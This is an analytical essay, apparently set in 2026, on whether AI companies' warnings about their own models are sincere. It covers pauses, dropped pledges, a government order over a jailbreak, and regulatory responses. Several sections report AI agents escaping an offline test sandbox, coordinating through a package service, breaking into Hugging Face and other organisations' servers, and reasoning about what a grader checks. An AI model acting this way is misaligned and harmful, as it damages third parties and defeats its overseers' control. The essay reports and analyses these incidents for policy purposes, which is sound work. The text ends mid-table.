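Anthropic also paused some of its work after its models broke into three outside organisations. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused training those models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Most of that training had resumed by 1 September, when Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

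As with OpenAI, the incidents gave Anthropic little choice but to act. Anthropic told the public about its pause only after most of the work had restarted, which suggests that publicity was not the main purpose. But the announcement also came two weeks after OpenAI had announced its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause, and a company with a reputation for caution would hardly want to seem less careful than its rival.

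Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed better security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and better alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

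In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know whether the delay happened, since outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Anthropic had already told investors in its October S-1 that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", which partly answers these doubts. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

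UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. If this were untrue, employees would know, and one might tell a journalist. The company says it has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

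Anthropic gave up less than six lost weeks would suggest. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, so it may be able to rent them some of the capacity it would have used for pretraining. It released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day. Amodei claims a larger sacrifice over Mythos, which he says Anthropic held back from February to June, probably losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

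Despite these reasons to discount it, the November delay is one of the better pieces of evidence for sincerity. No emergency required it, and it took up scarce researchers' time and gave rivals a chance to catch up. It is also roughly what a company should do if it intends to go no faster than it must.

### Anthropic's refusal of military uses

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Claude became the first frontier model that the government cleared for its classified networks, according to Fudan University. Anthropic still barred customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or building it into fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

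The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to the government's supply chain, according to The Next Web, and ended its contracts. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that Anthropic went to court over both decisions. The label could have hurt Anthropic more than the lost contracts, because other companies that sell to the military might also have stopped using Claude.

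The refusal also made Anthropic popular. Claude topped Apple's download charts within days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), which recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults that spring, found praise for the refusal among supporters of both parties. A 79-year-old woman said she would be more interested in using Claude because of the company's ethics. But most respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart.

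Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by June, so the dispute evidently didn't ruin the company, but it could not have known that in advance. A company that only wanted to look principled could have chosen a less risky cause than a dispute with its own government. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will take a large commercial risk to limit how people use its models. It doesn't show that anyone there expects AI to escape human control, because someone could object to mass surveillance and still think the idea of AI causing human extinction is absurd.

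### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. The commitment had been part of its safety policy since 2023. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

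Anthropic explained in its new policy, quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This repeats the earlier argument about careless rivals, now as official policy. Anthropic knew about rivals when it made the promise, and its founders had left one of them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the companies helped create their own excuse. He told Axios that if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, "the race dynamic might not have ...".

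Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge was partly honest. It could have kept the pledge and called whatever safeguards it had adequate, which would have looked better and been easier. Dropping it openly invited the criticism that followed, so a company concerned only with appearances would probably have kept it.

But the change makes Anthropic's other promises weaker evidence of sincerity. A public promise is good evidence only if breaking it hurts the company, and Anthropic went on to multiply its revenue and hold the largest share sale in history. Amodei has said the company would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but this is much vaguer than the old pledge. It includes no test for when that point has been reached and gives nobody outside the company the power to decide that it has.

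### Slowdowns that depend on rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei set out his main proposal for a slowdown, which had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever anyone else did, but the other two need other people's agreement.

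Anthropic has delayed pretraining, so Mowshowitz is slightly too categorical when he reads the S-1 as confirming that the company won't slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), so Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. A sincere company in a race might choose something like that, but so might one that wanted publicity, particularly as Anthropic decides for itself which research is exempt as safety work.

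The embedded evaluators are worth more because they can contradict the company. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, Tech Trenches reports. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This limited what the public learned, but METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence.

OpenAI's offers also depend on other developers. In a November essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a common limit on their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better, but he did not announce an agreement or a rule. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, their statement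 has no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

A company gives up little by making an offer like this when nobody expects the others to accept. That objection applied to Anthropic's June proposal, but it weakened in September, when Altman backed Amodei's call and, ABC7 reported, said companies should start coordinating without waiting for a law. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can break competition law, so the companies may need a government's help. But they could ask for permission to make one specific agreement, and if it were refused, they would not be to blame for the lack of an agreement.

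### Computing contracts that run to 2045

The companies are discussing a slowdown while committing to buy computing power that would let them speed up. Anthropic's amended S-1 of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this within 12 months of 30 September. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

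Anthropic can't easily get out of its computing contracts. In an earlier draft of its IPO filing, it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to Reuters, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, and that the commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate.

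Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay its bills, and a long halt could bankrupt it. Amodei may sincerely intend to stop if he concludes that safe AI is impossible, but each contract makes stopping more expensive and so gives him another reason not to reach that conclusion.

The contracts don't show that he thinks AI is safe, because someone who believed a careful company had to stay at the frontier would buy chips too. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or study safety, but in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of its computing spending went on training, research and internal use.

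### The Hugging Face attack

The companies have also given up some of their reputation by publishing embarrassing facts. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack describes specific failures by its own staff, which makes it a better test of candour than a general warning about extinction.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they used a service that supplied software packages as a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. They mostly discussed 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. While searching for answers, they found exposed login credentials online, combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's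 software, and ran code on dozens of its servers. About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR figures reported in Exame.

Most of the agents already had the right answer. They had read about the test online and reasoned that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

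The order in which people learned of this matters for judging OpenAI's candour:

- Late May: An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 4 to 8 July: The agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed.
- 10 to 13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face.
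- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 19 and 20 July: An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the intrusion to its own agents.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly admitted its part.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood published an independent investigation.

OpenAI disclosed its connection to the Hugging Face break-in within about a day of discovering it. It deserves only moderate credit for this, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and somebody might have traced it to OpenAI.

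The report of 26 August is more impressive. OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack and that it should have responded earlier. It also admitted that it had not switched on its monitoring for these tests, and that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators might have found some of this anyway. Still, admitting to missed warning signs is unlikely to impress customers, even if an agent that can break into a server might.

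In the same report, OpenAI also makes claims that help its case. It says that the incident didn't affect customer data, and that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. These claims may well be true, but OpenAI had an obvious incentive to publish them, so they need outside confirmation more than its admissions do. OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and said other companies' models would soon be as capable. That is a sensible warning, and it also spreads the responsibility.

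Anthropic's disclosure came days after OpenAI's. It covered tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic may not have known about the break-ins in April, but OpenAI's announcement would have given it a strong reason to look for them or to publish what it had already found.

### The Medicare portal case

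OpenAI was slower to report an incident involving an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the incident in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks, compared with about one day for Hugging Face.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI was reviewing a huge amount of old activity by its agents and may have needed time to work out what had happened in each case. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. But in July the victim had already gone public, so OpenAI had much less to gain from waiting. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though they fit the suspicion that companies admit things faster when someone else is likely to reveal them.

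A regulator should care about this delay even if OpenAI's general warnings are sincere. Australia could have used prompt notice to check its own systems, whereas a statement that AI is dangerous gave it nothing to act on.

### What each act supports

| Act | Voluntary? | Cost | Reversible? | Would a company that only wanted to look careful do it? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes, after a public break-in | Delayed research and continuing monitoring costs | Yes | Probably | OpenAI had trouble controlling its models |
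| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, under growing pressure | 11 days, then offline training | Yes, it ended on 1 October | It might pause, but would have less reason to make the repairs | The same trouble, and some real caution |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Sales of one model | Yes | Possibly | Caution, or ordinary quality control |
| Postponing OpenAI's share sale | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Possibly | Very little, since market conditions could explain it |
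| Anthropic's summer pauses | Yes, after three break-ins | Several weeks of some training and testing | Yes | Probably, but it would have announced them sooner | Some real caution |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Yes | At least six weeks, and researchers' time | Yes | Possibly, because outsiders can't check the dates | Sincerity, moderately |
| Refusing military uses | Yes | Contracts, and a government blacklisting | Only partly | Unlikely, given the risk | Willingness to pay for a principle, but not fear of extinction |
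| Dropping the pledge to pause | Yes | Trust | Yes | No | Candour, and doubt about later promises |
| Offering to slow down if rivals do | Yes | Almost nothing until they agree | Yes | Yes | Little either way |
| Signing computing contracts | Yes | $900.9 billion for Anthropic | Mostly not | No, they bring no credit for caution | An intention to keep building |
| OpenAI's report on Hugging Face | Partly | Embarrassment | No | It would probably omit the missed warning signs | The incident was real, and OpenAI was fairly candid about it |
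| OpenAI's report to Australia | Unclear | Embarrassment | No | It would have reported sooner | Slower disclosure when no victim has gone public |

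## How governments have treated the admissions

Governments have struggled to judge why developers warn about their own products. Some officials took the warnings at face value and proposed laws, while others suspected a lobbying tactic and resisted regulation. The US government took its most forceful step in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw a model called Claude Fable 5 after another company had tested it. Officials then used Anthropic's own warnings to defend the decision.

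### The 2023 Senate hearing and later bills

Sam Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. The sympathetic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence, which was vague enough for Blumenthal to suggest that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs, and another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not yet told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world".

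Another senator, Dick Durbin, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to plead for regulation. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. They relied largely on testimony, including Altman's. Congress did not pass the proposal, and by 2025 Altman was arguing against government approval of new models.

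In 2026 legislators proposed bills on shutdown requirements and on banning superintelligence. The case for a shutdown requirement depends much less on the warnings being true than the case for a ban does. A reliable way to switch off a model is useful even if extinction is very unlikely, because it is also needed to stop an agent that breaks into another company's servers. A ban makes sense only if the danger is serious and nobody is likely to make the technology safe in time. To judge that, legislators have to rely heavily on forecasts, many of them from developers and their former employees.

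### Officials who suspected a strategy

The second Trump administration started from the opposite view. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Trump signed an order on the fourth day of his term that treated President Biden's AI safety policy as an obstacle to American leadership. Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's thinking at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

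Vance's question is useful for judging a rule, but an official can't learn from the answer what a model can do. When David Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, he cited the company's lobbying and Jack Clark's speech as evidence, and his argument had the same weakness. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. This was an opinion about who should be in charge and didn't address the evidence Amodei had cited. By then, Trump's administration had forced a frontier model off the market.

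### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Anthropic had said for two months that models of this class were too good at hacking to release publicly without such safeguards.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, and most users did not get Fable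 back until 1 July.

The US government ordered the suspension, although the order formally applied only to foreigners. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials meant to force a complete withdrawal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

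*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how it happened. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable and found a way round some of its safeguards (a "jailbreak"), which Amazon reported to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, says instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

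Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The government took action only against Anthropic's.

Accounts of the following day differ too. A senior White House official said the administration spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Someone close to Anthropic said nobody begged, and that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models but did not explain the threat. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the models, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and the models were offline by about 10 pm.

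### Anthropic's warnings as grounds

The immediate cause of the order was Amazon's report. Nothing shows that Anthropic's warnings were the formal grounds for it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited national security but gave no specific concern.

However, the warnings became part of the case against the company. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), the senior official told Politico that staff had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he then refused to take the system down over a known security flaw.

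Sacks, who had left his White House job but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, made a similar argument the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and that a company that put safety first would have withdrawn the model.

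Officials could also quote a much more recent essay, which Amodei published on 10 June, a day after the launch and two days before the order. He used Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the danger from frontier models and asked for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The argument from Anthropic's warnings has a gap, because Anthropic had called the model dangerous without its safeguards, and Fable had them. Amodei's earlier statements could not settle whether Amazon's method gave people the abilities that made Mythos dangerous or something much more ordinary. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the warnings had misled the officials. Willison said that decision-makers without technical knowledge had been hearing for months that models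 able to craft cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering eight months before he held it to its warning about Mythos. These positions are compatible, since he could think that Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI in general and still accept its claim about hacking, particularly after the UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and confirmed much of that claim. But the change makes warnings riskier for the companies that give them, because officials may not discount exaggerations meant to impress buyers, and may quote them when they take a company's product away.

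Fable's suspension gives some evidence about Anthropic's motives. The company had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed for its share sale when the government suspended Fable, its newest product. If Anthropic's warnings had been only advertising, the suspension was a good reason to stop them. Instead, Amodei gave a more alarming warning in September, and Anthropic included existential risk in its S-1 in October. That fits sincerity better than marketing, though abruptly going quiet would also have made the company's earlier warnings look insincere.

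### What Amazon's test showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed the findings and thought there was enough evidence of a serious weakness.

Anthropic disagreed from the start. After more than two weeks of checking, it reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the other models are publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

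Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read that report. She said the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and that the result should never have led to export controls.

Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed the order, considers the best reply to her, which is that a bypass might matter even if its first users got nothing dangerous from it, just as a bear's escape from its cage is a problem even if the bear only eats some flowers. He answers that someone could test this directly, using real, unrepaired software that Mythos had found a way to attack and weaker models had not. The test would show whether a person using the bypass on Fable does any better than one using a weaker model. None of the officials quoted in the press described such a test.

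The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, later examined Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic is the only public source for this verdict. If it is accurate, Lutnick's department had suspended a model whose safeguards its own experts thought highly of.

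The order also made independent checking harder. Mowshowitz notes that it shut out the UK AI Security Institute because its staff are foreign. Prime Minister Keir Starmer reportedly asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies but did not get one.

### Other possible reasons for the order

Officials can have mixed motives too. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

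Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the conversations about Fable. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Amazon's jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

Officials were also angry with Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, quotes one who told Axios, "They screwed us," and reports that the White House resented the company's use of a security expert it considered a "radical Democrat". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out of the Pentagon three months earlier. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks insisted that the order had nothing to do with that dispute.

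It is hard to know how much each of these mattered, but they make the order weak evidence that the administration believed Anthropic's general warnings. Officials worried about China or annoyed with Amodei could have quoted his nuclear comparison without accepting it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the export rules for publicly available AI services.

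### How the suspension ended

Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5* reports that Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, replaced Amodei as the lead negotiator. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for research. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls reserved the right to reconsider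 if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The Trump administration had come to office opposing safety rules, but it was now reviewing frontier models before the public could use them. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the company had said this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a week before Fable's release. By late June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let the government review their models voluntarily, and officials were pressing Meta to join them, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed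 in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4*.

This is fairly close to what Anthropic had been asking for, and a critic could call it a victory for the company's strategy. But it seems unlikely that Anthropic planned it, since the company lost its best product for nearly three weeks. Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. It said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

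The dispute exposed the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

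Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The proposal is sensible, but its main author had just lost an argument with the government over this question, so someone else should probably set the scores.

### Inquiries after the break-ins

Officials who investigated the incidents of summer 2026 could largely ignore developers' motives for admitting risk. In September Senator Hawley, who had helped write the 2023 licensing proposal, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He could ask what the agents did, when OpenAI's staff first noticed and whom they told, and the answers would not depend on whether Altman believes that AI could cause extinction.

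The European Commission sent requests for information in August, the month it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI told Australia in September about the incident involving the country's Medicare portal, and Australia's parliament later held a hearing. Requests and hearings can produce documents and dates that a company would not volunteer in a speech, but they are not findings of wrongdoing.

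The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is a less clear example. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that admission can't have prompted the investigation. The attack may still have given the FTC more to investigate.

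### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

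By signing the accord, Trump accepted at least part of the warning, since a government that thought superintelligence was pure marketing would have no reason to ask for controls on it. But he left most of the checking to the companies, which run the internal controls and appoint the boards. The outside auditor is the most promising part, provided that someone other than the company chooses it and can see its full report. Otherwise the accord has the weakness that Conrad Stosz saw in the California auditing bills.

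The signatures are also poor evidence of what the companies believe, since nobody can enforce the promise. Nvidia signed, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects talk of catastrophe.

The administration's responses were badly out of proportion. In June it took two models off the market within about a day over a bypass that may have been trivial. In September it answered warnings about losing control of superintelligence with a voluntary agreement. Officials had a specific report about Fable from a company they trusted, but only forecasts about superintelligence.

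### Whether a warning alone has moved a government

General warnings do seem to have moved governments, at least to gather information. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in May 2023, and that November his government launched what is now the AI Security Institute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. California's disclosure law, SB 53, followed in 2025. None of these steps followed an AI disaster. It's hard to say how much the developers' warnings contributed, because ChatGPT had just made AI famous and independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio were giving similar warnings.

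No government seems to have made a developer withdraw a model because of a general warning alone. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but it did so over privacy concerns, shortly after OpenAI leaked some users' data.

The government's treatment of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, allows a rough comparison. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, the government responded by working with the company on who should have access. According to Axios, officials threatened export controls in late May or early June, but the threat concerned access to Mythos by a foreign organisation with suspected links to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic told the government several times that it was about to release Fable, and a source close to the company says nobody objected. Lutnick sent his letter the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

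## How a regulator can weigh an admission whose motive is unknown

A regulator usually has to decide how to respond to a warning before anyone can establish the developer's motive. Sincerity, strategy and marketing each justify a different legal response, but all three give the regulator some reason to examine the hazard.

### What follows from each reading

If a developer means its warning, the warning shows that it knew of a hazard. A company that foresaw a danger has more trouble explaining to a judge why it took no precautions, and American courts generally let one side use the other's public statements as evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI of testing "models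 it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also cited OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

OpenAI's August report says that staff had seen forbidden internet access weeks before the attack. That is much better evidence that the company knew about the gap its agents escaped through than a decade of general warnings, which don't show such knowledge.

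If the admissions are sincere, that is also a reason to make developers prove a model is safe before using or selling it. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Anthropic's risk reports are an early attempt at similar proof for AI. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. METR's review doesn't show that the model was dangerous, but under a rule requiring proof of safety, Anthropic would have had to make a stronger case.

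If the warning is strategic, a regulator should distrust the remedy that comes with it but still examine the hazard. US law rarely allows the strategy itself to be punished. In the 1950s a group of railroads wanted laws that would hurt long-distance truckers, so they paid for a publicity campaign against trucking and made much of it look like the work of independent groups. The truckers sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not forbid the campaign, because people may ask the government for laws even when they want to harm a rival. A developer that exaggerated a danger to get a favourable law would probably have similar protection.

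If the warning is marketing, the company should have evidence for it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Since 1972, when it decided a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the FTC has expected advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the SEC has also fined companies for misleading investors about their use of AI.

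This rule works for a claim that somebody can test, such as "our model finds software flaws that no other model can". It works badly for "AI might kill everyone", because that is a prediction, and executives usually make it in essays and speeches, which have more legal protection than advertisements. This kind of law is probably easier to use against reassurances. Bonta, who is relying partly on California's own law against unfair competition, says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

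Asking a company to substantiate a frightening claim is useful because the company has to produce its test results, which the regulator would also need if the danger were real.

### A worked decision

The value of inspecting the hazard first depends on the inspection's cost and reliability. In an invented example with arbitrary units, an unaddressed danger would cost society 100, restricting the model would cost 20 and remove the danger, and a perfectly reliable inspection would cost 2.

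The chances of danger in this table come from the earlier Bayes' rule example: 10% if the listener gives the warning no weight, about 17% if the firm may be either honest or marketing, and 40% after a costly act.

| Chance of danger | Do nothing | Restrict at once | Inspect, and restrict only if there is danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| About 17% | 16.7 | 20 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

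At a 10% chance of danger, the regulator pays 2 for the inspection and has a 10% chance of then paying 20 for the restriction, so the average cost is 4. Inspecting first is cheapest in all three rows, and it remains cheapest at any chance of danger between 2.5% and 90%. People who disagree about the company's motives can therefore still agree to inspect.

Without a reliable test, the regulator has to choose between doing nothing and restricting the model. Restricting is better only if the chance of danger is above 20%, because at 20% the expected harm (20% of 100) equals the loss from restricting. The decision now depends on how the regulator reads the company's motive. A regulator who thinks the warning is worthless, or who can't tell honesty from marketing, should leave the model alone, while one who has seen a costly act should restrict it.

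Real tests fall between these cases. The next table shows the average cost of inspecting for a regulator who always follows the result of a test that is sometimes wrong, both when there is danger and when there is none.

| Chance of danger | Right 90% of the time | 80% | 70% | 60% | Best choice without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
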